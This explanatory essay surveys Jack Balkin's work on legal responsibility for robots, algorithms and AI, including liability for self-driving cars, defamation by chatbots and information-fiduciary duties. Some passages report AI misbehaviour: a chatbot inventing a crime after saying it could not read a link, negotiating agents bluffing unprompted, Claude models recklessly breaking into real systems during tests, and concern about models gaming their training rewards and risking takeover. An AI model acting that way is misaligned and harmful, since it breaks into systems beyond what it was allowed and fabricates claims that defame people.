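# Jack Balkin on robots, algorithms and the people responsible for them

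## A self-driving car with many makers: the 2015 essay and the three laws that followed

Jack Balkin is a professor at Yale Law School, where he holds a chair in constitutional law and the First Amendment, the part of the United States Constitution that protects free speech. In 1997 he founded the school's Information Society Project, which he directs. Stanford Law School's short profile, *Jack Balkin*, describes the project as an interdisciplinary centre for the study of law and new information technologies. Since 2015 he has also written about robots and artificial intelligence. He argues that when a machine does harm or makes something valuable, the law should divide rights and duties among the people and companies around it. He calls the setting for this law the Algorithmic Society, in which algorithms, robots and AI agents make many social and economic decisions.

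Balkin's argument began as a reply to Ryan Calo, who teaches law at the University of Washington. Calo had asked what lawyers could apply to robots from twenty years of arguing about the internet. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) defined a robot as an artificial system that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. Calo held that robots have three essential qualities (embodiment, emergence and social valence), and that these would drive the legal debate much as the internet's qualities had driven the earlier one.

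Embodiment matters because robots run on software, and software failures had until then mostly caused people to lose money or data. American courts had shielded software makers from claims over such losses. Hardly anyone thinks of suing Microsoft when Word freezes and loses a manuscript. In 1996 Congress also protected online platforms from liability for what their users say. Calo thought legislators would find it hard to give the same protection to a company whose code can physically injure people.

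Emergence is behaviour by a robot or AI system that its makers and users did not predict. Engineers often want it. For example, Gillette reportedly fed design parameters into a program and got back a patentable idea for a toothbrush. Calo preferred "emergence" to "autonomy", which suggests that the machine has decided something, and he saw nothing like intent in the robots of the day. Social valence is people's tendency to respond to robots as they would to living things. Calo cited a report from Iraq of a soldier who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a disabled robot.

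### Against essential qualities

Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, called Calo's account "just terrific" but rejected its starting point. He doubted that a technology has essential qualities that lawyers can list before applying the law to them. A technology's important features depend on how people use it, and people keep finding uses that its designers did not foresee. In his plainest example, the mobile phone, he wrote that thirty years earlier people might have said its essence was making calls away from home. By 2015 its owners were using it for so much else that the word "phone" seemed outdated.

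The internet's seemingly essential features changed in the same way over a shorter time. In 1991, before the World Wide Web had spread, people used the internet mostly for e-mail and exchanging files. An observer would probably have listed its essential features as free movement across borders, fast and cheap transmission of information, and anonymous communication. By 1999 it was clearer that states could control traffic and that users had less anonymity than they had supposed, and the worry had shifted to filtering and surveillance. By 2008 the most prominent feature seemed to be how easily strangers could organise themselves, for instance in open-source software projects. Internet law based on the 1991 list would have focused on the wrong features.

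Balkin's other objection was that physical injury stands out to lawyers who think about robots because judges and Congress had earlier chosen to limit liability for other kinds of digital harm. If courts had made software companies pay for lost manuscripts from the start, a robot that breaks a leg would look like another case of the same kind. Physical harm is also not always the worst kind, since trading algorithms can destabilise a securities market without physically injuring anyone.

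Balkin and Calo disagree less than the word "essential" suggests. Calo had himself written that legal debates about the internet were never about packet switching, the technique by which networks move data, but about the kinds of communication it permits, which is already a point about use. Still, the disagreement has practical consequences, and the best example comes from Calo. Nevada passed a pioneering law on driverless cars in 2011 with Google's vehicle in mind. As Calo told Hendrix in *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (2025), the law in effect covered any car in which a computer did what a driver would otherwise do. Luxury carmakers noticed that this included adaptive cruise control, lane correction and self-parking, and the legislature had to start over. It had mistaken one company's version of the technology for the whole of it, which is much the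 mistake Balkin had warned against.

Calo now says that people perceive technology as exceptional although it is not. But the method he recommends to lawyers still begins by separating what is essential to a technology from what is contingent. Others have moved closer to Balkin. Kaminski (2021), in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene*, sets out both positions and repeats her earlier view that a feature of a machine disrupts the law only where existing law makes that feature relevant. She also quotes the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard, who complain that lawyers who ask whether each invention is exceptional end up reinventing the same rules.

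### The car and the people who made it

Balkin kept Calo's idea of emergence but broadened the explanation. Calo had traced unpredictable behaviour mainly to complicated algorithms, including those that learn from experience. Balkin also traced it to the way people build and connect modern software. He suggested that self-driving cars could form a giant network and constantly send each other information about local driving conditions. Each car might also regularly download operating system updates without its owner's knowledge.

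Suppose that one of these cars swerves onto a pavement and breaks a pedestrian's leg. It had installed an update the night before, and just before the swerve it received a false report of an obstacle from another car. One firm built the sensors, another wrote the steering software, and a volunteer had written an open-source component of that software some years earlier. Every part passed its own tests. Most of these details come from Balkin's essay, which also lists people the pedestrian might sue: the owner, the operator, the retailer, the designer of the hardware, the designer of the operating system and the programmers, "to name only a few possibilities".

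The case would be easy if somebody had programmed the car to run people down. But nobody in the pedestrian's case had the state of mind, such as purpose or knowledge, that some laws require for liability. Lawyers call this requirement mens rea, and most serious crimes include it.

That leaves negligence, the usual basis for a claim over an accident. The claimant must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen, and that this failure caused the injury. There is no need to prove that the defendant meant to hurt anyone. The volunteer, like anyone who helps to put a new kind of car on the road, can foresee that some such car will one day injure somebody. But Balkin thought that how and when it would happen might not be "particularly foreseeable" to each of the possible defendants. A court can hold nearly all of them responsible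 if it defines the risk broadly, as some injury at some time, but it may find that none of them could have foreseen the accident if it defines the risk as this update combining with that false report.

Causation is a further problem for the pedestrian. A software bug may come from the combination of several people's changes without being present in any one of them. Balkin called assigning responsibility in such cases "fiendishly difficult" and thought it would get harder as programs learned to modify their own code. The openness that lets so many people improve the car also gives hackers more points of attack, so a hacker may have contributed to the swerve as well.

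Courts have an old rule for accidents that the victim cannot explain. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the victim need not prove what went wrong inside. The owner must explain it, because barrels do not normally fall into the street when a business is careful. But Calo points out that the victim must first show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. He raises this difficulty for a hospital in which several robotic systems treat one patient. The same difficulty arises with the self-driving car, because perhaps no one has exclusive control over it.

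The traditional way around these problems is strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for a harm without proof of fault. Balkin gave it one sentence, writing that it may stifle innovation in a young field and may be the wrong tool for criminal law. He offered no evidence for the worry about innovation, and an obvious objection is that the pedestrian bears the cost of the broken leg when the companies escape liability. The worry is more persuasive when there are many makers. A firm that must pay for every accident involving its code, including accidents caused by other people's modifications, has a good reason to stop others from modifying it, and volunteers have a good reason to stop contributing. Calo, who wanted robotics to stay open to outside programmers, had a similar concern.

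Strict liability would also solve only part of the problem. American law in 2015 already allowed people to recover from commercial sellers of defective products without proving negligence. But Calo noted that courts generally treated only tangible things as products, which left the status of robot software uncertain. A claimant who no longer has to prove fault must also still show whose product did the damage, unless legislators choose someone, such as the manufacturer or the owner, to pay in every case. That would be workable, but it would mean accepting that the payer will sometimes have done nothing wrong.

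Calo floated a criminal offence for people who put into use a technology physically capable of a specific harm, if that harm then occurs, whether or not they expected it. Balkin was more hesitant about using criminal law. His position seems sounder, since a conviction assigns blame as well as imposing a penalty, though Calo had in mind only a misdemeanour, meant to check the careless use of dangerous machines.

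This is the background to the essay's best-known phrase, "code is lawless". Balkin was reversing a slogan of Lawrence Lessig, a scholar of internet law, who had argued that "code is law" because hardware and software can constrain what people do much as statutes can. For example, software that caps a car's speed at 100 miles an hour keeps the driver under that limit more reliably than any police force could. Balkin meant that a self-learning system may be neither predictable nor bound by human expectations of proper behaviour, not that robots are beyond the reach of the courts. Both slogans can be true of the same car if its software limits its speed as designed but also steers it onto the pavement for reasons nobody intended.

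Balkin expected a good deal of opportunism under this much uncertainty. People will claim the credit and the legal protection when their machines produce something valuable. A company might claim the rights in an invention its program came up with, or argue that its search engine's rankings are its own speech and so protected by the First Amendment. But when the machines destroy property, infringe copyright or defame someone, the same people will say that they could not have known. The car's maker, likewise, will credit good engineering for a million safe miles but attribute the swerve to emergent behavior.

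In Hendrix's interview ten years later, Calo makes the related point that technology hides human decisions and the human responsibility for them. In 2015, Balkin asked for "a rational allocation of benefits and responsibilities" but left open what it would be. He did not go as far as one tempting remedy, which is to make whoever claims a machine's output as their own answer for its harms.

### Standing in for people

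When a person drove the car, an injured pedestrian could sue the driver, and a court could judge how careful the driver had been. Now a machine has taken the driver's place. Balkin saw the difficulty over responsibility as one case of what he called the substitution effect, meaning the consequences of letting machines stand in for people or animals for some purposes only.

He offered the idea as an improvement on Calo's social valence. He observed that people rarely mistake a robot for a living thing, but treat it as one in certain respects and reserve the right to stop. He compared the robot to a substitute teacher, who teaches the class fractions but may not get its full respect, and probably gets no share in the regular teacher's pension. A program that speaks can produce the same effect without a moving body, and people have long associated speech with humanity more closely than they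 have movement.

Some substitution is emotional and almost involuntary. A patient blames the surgical robot for a botched operation. A soldier mourns the robot that disarmed bombs for his unit, and credits it with courage and comradeship. Other substitution is deliberate. A government may prefer robot soldiers because they have no families and do not come home in body bags, so it loses less political support when they are destroyed. An employer may like that robots do not join unions or need coffee breaks. Balkin also imagined courts attributing mens rea to an algorithm as a legal fiction, so that they could apply familiar rules about employers and accomplices to the humans who own, operate or design it.

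Balkin claims that a robot "substitute", though the word suggests something second-rate, can outperform a person because it replaces only part of one. The robot carer does not tire of its patient, and the robot soldier does not develop post-traumatic stress, since neither is fully human. The same can be said of a self-driving car, which steers without getting drunk or drowsy. But a human driver also has a licence to lose and usually some fear of prison, and other people relied on those safeguards. They disappear with the driver unless the law attaches them to somebody else. For Balkin that is whoever deploys the machine, because people who deal with a robot are dealing with its deployers "even when we do not realize it".

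Early discussion of AI law largely followed this path. In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski (2023), who is affiliated with the Information Society Project, recalls that it centred on the substitution effect, that is, on what happens to accident liability when an automated car replaces a driver, to medical liability when an algorithm replaces a doctor, or to justice when an AI system replaces a judge. Regulators, she observes, then took a different approach. The European Union's AI Act, still a draft when she wrote, is an example of risk regulation, in which an expert agency typically tries to reduce harms across a whole population before they happen. The favourite instrument is the impact assessment, in which a system's developer or user studies its likely harms.

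The many-makers problem helps explain the turn to risk regulation. If tracing one swerve to one programmer is hopeless, it makes sense to inspect the cars in advance, and Kaminski lists the difficulty of proving causation among the reasons why liability rules struggle with AI. Calo had predicted in 2015 that robots would push several areas of law toward managing risk. But inspecting cars in advance does not compensate the people they injure. Kaminski also objects that risk regulation assumes that people will adopt the technology and need only adjust it, and that it deals badly with harms to dignity or autonomy, which are hard to measure. She would keep elements of liability alongside it, so the older question of who is responsible for a machine that takes a person's place remains.

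### Laws for the people who use robots

Balkin's 2015 essay described that question better than it answered it. He attempted an answer in a lecture on 27 October 2016, which he published in 2017 as *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*. The lecture's announcement, Ohio State University's *The Sidley Austin Distinguished Lecture on Big Data Law and Policy* (2016), included the questions of whether the new algorithmic society needs ground rules and whether a government could set them without violating the First Amendment.

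The article's title borrows from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots are all programmed with three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or through inaction allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders; and it must protect its own existence. Earlier laws take priority over later ones. Asimov's laws instruct machines, but Balkin wrote in the article's abstract that the laws of robotics for the Algorithmic Society should instead bind human beings and their organisations. Looking for morals inside the machine risks what he calls the homunculus fallacy, the false belief that a little person with good or bad intentions sits inside the program.

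His own three laws are these:

1. Those who operate robots, algorithms and AI agents are information fiduciaries, businesses that owe special duties of good faith to the people whose data they hold, and they owe those duties to their end-users, clients and customers.
2. Private businesses that are not information fiduciaries nevertheless have duties toward the general public.
3. The central public duty is to avoid algorithmic nuisance, which means using computing power to make the public bear the costs of one's own activity, as a polluter does.

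Under these laws, a passenger hurt in a crash is a customer and can appeal to the first law, while a pedestrian hurt in the same crash has no agreement with anyone and has to rely on the other two. The laws also change what a court would need to find out. In 2015 the problem was to determine which of the many people involved had caused the car to swerve, whereas the first law places the duty on the operator, no matter who wrote the code. That is simpler, provided that one can say who the operator is. With a networked car, it could be the owner in the front seat or the company that sends out the updates, and the abstract that Balkin posted does not specify which.

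In 2009, some years before Balkin, the engineers Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University proposed three laws to replace Asimov's. Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) prints them next to the originals. Woods thought that Asimov had never meant his laws for engineers, since the plots of the stories depend on gaps in the laws. The engineers' first law forbids humans to deploy a robot unless the people and the machine together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires the robot to respond to humans as appropriate for their roles, and the third requires it to have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly. These two laws are worded as duties of the robot, but designers would have to carry them out. Balkin's laws explicitly bind people and businesses,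 and they deal chiefly with the abuse of information and computing power, while Murphy and Woods were thinking about robots that might drive off a ledge.

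## A chatbot that invents a crime: responsibility for machines without intentions

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand.com, used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit that a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. Then he pasted in a link to the whole document. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after he tried several more times it produced a summary anyway. This summary described the suit as a case about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer, and it gave the treasurer's name as Mark Walters. Walters is a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, and the real complaint did not accuse him of embezzlement.

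Walters sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial. A case note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), gives the fullest account of the court's reasons. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as a statement of fact. OpenAI's terms warned of errors, ChatGPT had replied that it could not read the document, and Riehl, who already knew about the lawsuit, found within an hour and a half that the accusation was false. The judge also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and had not rebutted expert testimony that OpenAI led its industry in reducing such errors. Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss.

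The finding on fault matters most for Balkin's argument. According to the ABA Journal, Walters's lawyer had said that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements". The judge answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Goldman thought the claim so weak that the ruling settles little. He also pointed out that the court had judged OpenAI by industry practice, which a company of that size more or less sets itself.

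Courts may also give the disclaimers less weight in future. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts can keep assuming that users disbelieve what a chatbot tells them, as people come to rely on chatbots without checking. Riehl was unusually well informed because he had the real complaint to hand, which an employer looking up a job applicant would not.

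### The little person in the program

ChatGPT made a false accusation against Walters without any intent to deceive or harm him. It runs on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting what is likely to come next. When asked to summarise a lawsuit, it tends to produce text that reads like a summary, with a defendant and an accusation, whether or not it has the facts. Asking why ChatGPT lied commits the homunculus fallacy, the belief in a little person inside the program, which Balkin warned against in 2017.

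The fallacy does little harm in conversation, but a company can use it to try to avoid responsibility. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. When he claimed it, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill then before the state's legislature, recounts the case. The bill would bar such defences, though the committee's staff knew of no defendant who had won with one.

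The governor signed AB 316 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Two business groups had objected that courts might read an earlier version as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted text lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

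Those exceptions leave defendants considerable room to contest liability. The maker of the car that hit the pedestrian could no longer defend itself in a California court by saying that the car swerved of its own accord. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the swerve, which is nearly the same defence when the behaviour is emergent. AB 316 would not have helped Walters either, even in California, because OpenAI did not win by blaming ChatGPT. It won partly because he could not prove that anyone at the company had been at fault.

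### Fault without a guilty mind

Parts of defamation, copyright and criminal law make liability depend on mens rea. Giving up the homunculus means accepting that a program has no state of mind. If the people who run it did not intend the harm either, a business might escape these laws by replacing an employee with a program. Balkin and his Yale Law School colleague Ian Ayres set out to close this gap in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024). Their principle is that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

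Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies that courts already apply to people. One is to ascribe an intention, which means treating an actor as having intended something regardless of what the actor actually had in mind. In tort law, someone who acts knowing that an injury is substantially certain to follow counts as having intended it. Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

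The other remedy is an objective standard, such as reasonable care, which judges conduct regardless of what the actor intended. In contract law, for example, a signature commits people to what a reasonable person would take it to mean. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program behaved reasonably in cases where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human being. They would keep the rule for humans where it is already stricter than reasonable care, as it is for fiduciaries.

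These remedies can lead to different results. OpenAI can foresee that ChatGPT will sometimes invent an accusation. If courts presumed that the program intends whatever is foreseeable, OpenAI might have to pay for each invented accusation regardless of its precautions, which the Georgia judge refused to require. Ayres and Balkin avoid this problem by relying on reasonable care when they discuss defamation. They never work through a case whose outcome depends on ascribing an intention to the program, so it is hard to tell how much they want that remedy to accomplish.

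An objective standard would change the law most for public figures. Under the First Amendment, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin consider why such rules exist. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required proof of what the speaker understood, because people who fear a mistaken prosecution may keep quiet about things they have a right to say. A present-day program has no political liberty to lose, and the threat of a lawsuit does not deter it from producing lawful speech. According to the magazine Security Management, a Munich court took a similar view in 2026, holding that Google's AI-generated search summaries lack free-speech protection because an algorithm produces them. Google said it would appeal.

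The threat of a lawsuit does frighten companies, however. If OpenAI risked a claim over every careless falsehood about a senator, its cheapest precaution would be to stop ChatGPT from discussing senators, and users would lose the accurate answers along with the false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts apply the same standard whether they are protecting speakers or listeners, and that nobody excuses a malicious libel because readers wanted to hear it. This does not fully answer the objection, because the malice rule already serves readers by letting honest but careless speakers keep speaking. Their comparison with defective products offers a better answer. Courts judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, and they could count the lost answers as a drawback of excessive caution.

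The product comparison also determines what each party owes. A journalist is supposed to investigate before publishing, but a language model only responds to prompts, so Ayres and Balkin would not hold it to a journalist's standard. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test the system and keep updating it as problems appear. They would also have to warn users of the risks and take foreseeable misuse into account. A warning would not excuse a careless design. A company that hosts a program for others would have to make it reasonably safe for ordinary use if a reasonable person would know it might do harm. If one firm trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells access, each firm's duty would depend on its role.

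People who write prompts do have intentions, so Ayres and Balkin would apply ordinary defamation law to them, with a few additions. Someone who designs a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether true or false, would act with actual malice. Other users would have to take reasonable steps to check the output before spreading it, as Riehl did.

Under these rules, the Georgia court would have compared ChatGPT with a safer design, not OpenAI with a careful publisher, and the disclaimers would have mattered less in deciding fault. Walters would probably still have lost, because he had no evidence of what OpenAI should have done better and no loss to recover.

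A plaintiff can sometimes build a case against the company under existing rules by telling it about the problem. Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements from its AI systems, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. He alleged that he had been complaining on social media since December 2023, and that Google's legal department had received his letters before any of the 22 statements appeared. Adams (2026), the judge in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, let the case go ahead in July 2026. Starbuck will eventually have to show that the particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, and Adams noted that there is little case law on identifying those people when the publisher is an AI system. But if an employee read a complaint and left the fault in place, a court can at least examine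 that employee's state of mind.

The homunculus appears in this case too. Starbuck relied on supposed admissions by Google's AI that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constant fabrication. Adams accepted the admissions for the time being because a Delaware plaintiff only has to show at that stage that a claim is possible. Adams also allowed that the AI might understand its own design. That seems generous, since a chatbot's admissions come from the same process as the crimes it invents, and the engineers would be better witnesses.

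Ayres and Balkin treat copyright in much the same way. In the United States, wilful infringement can raise damages to $150,000 per work, but a language model cannot infringe wilfully. They propose a safe harbour that would let an AI company claim fair use if it had taken reasonable steps to reduce infringement. Fair use is the defence that permits some unlicensed copying. The steps might include filtering prompts and outputs and removing material when copyright owners ask. Courts would examine the company's precautions instead of comparing each output with each original.

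### Two experiments on purpose

The legal scholars Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI systems cannot have intentions because they lack minds, so courts must always trace responsibility to a human being. Gervais and Nay reply that judges infer intent from conduct and use it to allocate responsibility, and that legal intent has never described what is in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man who said he had signed away his farm as a joke had to sell it because his behaviour had looked serious. Gervais and Nay argue that if persistence and adaptation are signs of purpose in people, courts should not ignore them in machines.

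They ran two experiments to look for these signs. In one, an AI agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the researchers' test environment produced four kinds of failure: missing software, file permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. Across fifty trials with the failures in random order, the agent almost never repeated a command that had failed. It tried other methods, sometimes switching to another programming language. Sometimes it gave up, but it never replaced its goal with a different one. Oddly, it finished most often when all four kinds of failure were present, apparently because small fixes were then useless and it had to start again with a new approach.

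In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence without a template or script. One was told to keep costs down and obtain the source code, the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. All one hundred sessions ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted exchanges. The agents came up with contract terms that were not in their instructions. They also bluffed without being told to, opening with extreme offers and inventing budget limits.

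Gervais and Nay say that none of this shows consciousness or moral agency, and that controlled tests cannot stand for every system. They also disclose that an AI coding tool, Claude Code, designed, ran and initially evaluated the experiments with little human direction, which is a reason for someone else to repeat them. The server experiment shows less than the negotiation, because a person had given the agent the goal it held on to. The bluffing is more interesting because no person had chosen it as a means. But neither experiment has much bearing on Walters, because the accusation against him, unlike the bluffs, served no goal that anyone has identified.

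The two sides are closer than the charge of denial suggests. Ayres and Balkin say only that the AI agents "we currently have" lack the kind of intentions humans have. They would have courts ascribe intentions to programs, a strategy Gervais and Nay credit them with describing. Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for AI and leave responsibility with developers, deployers and users. If a business deploys a negotiating agent that deceives a customer, both pairs of writers would hold the business responsible.

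They differ more over criminal law. Ayres and Balkin would replace recklessness with a test of reasonableness where AI is involved. Under that test, a developer who was merely careless could be convicted of a crime, and they do not discuss whether that should happen. Gervais and Nay keep the requirement that a person consciously disregarded a serious risk, and use evidence about machines to help prove it. Once tests have shown that agents bluff, a firm that uses one in a sensitive market will find it harder to claim ignorance. A firm that declines to test its system may be guilty of wilful blindness. Gervais and Nay's approach to punishment seems better, because it depends on what people knew.

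### A law-abiding machine

Everyone discussed so far would apply the law to people. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues would also impose legal duties on AI agents. Their proposal concerns future agents that match human experts at anything done on a computer. They want developers to build these agents to refuse illegal orders, especially in government, where lawsuits are a weak safeguard because American law often gives officials and the state immunity. Today, an official who orders something illegal needs subordinates willing to do it, and AI agents that obeyed every order would remove that check.

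In their scheme an agent would be a "legal actor", with duties but not necessarily rights. They agree that a court should blame the stabber and not the knife. But if a knife could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

Some object that programs lack the mental states on which many duties depend. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that an intention may be little more than a disposition to pursue some end, which developers already try to train into their systems. Courts could look for intention in an agent's instructions or in the written reasoning that some models produce before they act. Legislators could also drop the mental element and forbid the conduct alone. An agent seeking someone's money would then break its rules by making a false statement, regardless of what it "knew".

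This puts laws back inside the machine, where Asimov had them, although the agents would read ordinary statutes instead of three fixed commands. It is compatible with most of what Balkin says, because developers have the duty to build such an agent, and O'Keefe and colleagues deny that they want to release developers from responsibility. Because an agent cannot pay damages itself, a duty imposed on it works in practice as a design requirement for the company that makes it.

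### When the machine does not stop

Balkin (2018) argued in *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society* that the fear of machines escaping human control distracts people from the companies behind the machines. That argument has become harder to make since then. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that the exercise was a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within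 three years. According to Forbes Australia, he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

Balkin's best reply is that companies still chose to build and deploy these systems. People at Anthropic set up the tests and trained the models, and Christiano's worry concerns a training method that companies use. Ayres and Balkin count the decision to use AI at all among the choices the law should regulate. The incidents even strengthen the case for liability. A developer who has read Anthropic's report will struggle to persuade a court that a similar break-in was unforeseeable, and foreseeability is the main argument AB 316 leaves open.

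But knowing whom to sue does not explain why the models carried on. To find out, engineers have to study the dispositions that training produced in the models, which they can do without believing there is a little person inside them. Liability also comes after the harm, and it requires a defendant who can pay and a court whose orders people obey. It might work for a break-in or a libel, but after a takeover there might be no such court. Anyone who takes that risk seriously has a reason to restrain companies before they deploy a system, so the fear of losing control can draw attention to the companies as easily as away from them.

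A legal duty to build law-abiding agents would apply at that earlier point. It would still depend on whether developers know how to build them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI agents may not follow the law by default and may be hard to make reliable.

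## A home assistant that reports on its owner: duties to users

The chatbot that accused Mark Walters went wrong, but a machine can also harm people while working as its makers intended. Balkin's 2015 essay gives the example of a companion robot in someone's home that sends personal data about its owner to a corporation. The owner feels betrayed, although nobody would think that a camera and a microphone could betray them. Balkin offered this as a case of the substitution effect, because the owner has let the robot stand in for a companion, and people expect companions to be discreet.

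Balkin's first law is about the company that receives a robot's data, because the company can be disloyal to the user, while the robot has no little person in it to break a promise. *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society* (Balkin, 2018) develops the point with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Whatever people say to Alexa goes to the servers of the business that runs it, so an owner who talks to it is "speaking to a corporation". Balkin counts smart cars, heating systems and even toasters as personal robots of the same kind. He writes that the typical consumer-protection problem has changed from a Coke bottle that explodes in your face in the twentieth century to one that spies on you in the twenty-first.

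Balkin compares home assistants to Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, who sees every foolish thing his employer Bertie Wooster does. Employers expected such servants to observe, serve and keep quiet. But Wooster paid Jeeves and could dismiss him, while the company that runs a home assistant keeps control of it and may have other customers for what it records.

### What a fiduciary owes

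In law, a fiduciary is someone who must act in good faith for another person, because that person has little choice but to trust them. Balkin traces the duty to inequalities of knowledge and power. A doctor learns things about a patient that someone could use against her, while the patient lacks the training to check the doctor's work and cannot easily treat herself. The law therefore requires doctors and lawyers to look after their clients' interests, avoid conflicts of interest and keep damaging information to themselves. Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, groups an information fiduciary's obligations into duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. Roughly, a fiduciary must not reveal what the client has disclosed, must handle it competently and must not use it against the client.

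Balkin thinks that internet providers, search engines, social media platforms and the companies behind home robots are in a similar position. They collect a lot of information about their users, who cannot see what the companies do with it. They also encourage users to trust them, and users have to trust them to benefit from the service. For example, an owner who asks Alexa for a cough remedy also tells Amazon about the cough.

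Balkin would still ask less of these companies than of a doctor. Doctors do not make their living from patients' data, but many online companies do, and the income helps pay for their services. Search engines and social media sites also have an interest in getting people to say as much as possible in public, even things they may later regret. And people expect a doctor, but not an internet provider, to warn them about their diet. The companies still have a duty not to behave like con artists, who win people's trust to get information from them and then work against their interests. Any further duties depend on the service. Someone who buys a device to run the house and remind her to take her pills may well expect it to look out for her, so by Balkin's reasoning its maker should owe her more than a social network does.

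The idea came out of constitutional law. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), a post on his blog, Balkin describes it as something he used to teach students about free speech and privacy. A company can challenge a privacy law by arguing that data is information, that information is speech, and that the First Amendment therefore protects its right to collect and sell data. Balkin compares this with the way industrial companies once used freedom of contract to resist regulation. He answers that information exchanged between a fiduciary and a client is not part of public discourse. A state can punish a doctor for revealing a patient's illness, but usually not a neighbour who noticed the patient's cough and gossiped about it. If the company behind the assistant is a fiduciary, a state can likewise restrict what the company does with the recordings.

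### Three uses of a cough

Suppose the owner asks the assistant about her cough every night for a week. The company could use the recordings to improve the assistant's answers, sell the information to an insurer, or have the assistant recommend a cough syrup made by a business partner. The duties Balkin proposes lead to a different verdict on each.

The company can most easily defend using recordings to improve the assistant's answers. An assistant has to process requests to carry them out, and few customers would be surprised that the company studies its mistakes. Balkin argues that a breach of trust depends on what users would reasonably find unexpected or abusive in that kind of service. The company must still protect the recordings. In his 2020 essay, Balkin adds that the duties must "run with the data", so a company that sent recordings to a contractor for transcription would have to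 ensure the contractor was trustworthy and legally bound by the same duties.

Selling the owner's information to the insurer breaches both confidentiality and loyalty, because the insurer wants it to charge her more or turn her away. Senator Maria Cantwell described a similar case in *Cantwell Opening Remarks at Hearing on AI's Acceleration*. A Seattle man's Chevrolet Bolt collected details of his driving without his knowledge, the details reached his insurer through data brokers, and his premium rose by 21%. If these duties passed to each buyer along with the data, every buyer would owe the driver the same loyalty the carmaker owes him, and an insurer could not accept that duty and then use the data against him. Nobody abuses a driver's trust when he knowingly shares his records in return for a discount.

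The cough syrup is a harder case. A doctor who took a commission for recommending it would have a conflict of interest even if the syrup worked. Balkin's lighter duty leaves room for advertising, so the company could presumably promote the syrup if it told the owner that the manufacturer had paid. It could not present a worse or more expensive product as the best one for her. But a spoken assistant often gives a single answer, without the separate space a website has for advertisements, so the owner may not notice when advice turns into advertising. Not being a con artist is too low a standard for this situation. A company that invites people to treat an answer as advice should have to give the answer it would have given without the payment.

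Balkin also wants the model to protect the owner from the state. Under the American third-party doctrine, people generally lose their constitutional protection against searches for information they have given to someone else. Balkin would not apply the doctrine to information fiduciaries. The police would need a warrant for the recordings, because the owner could reasonably expect the company not to betray her.

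### Users and shareholders

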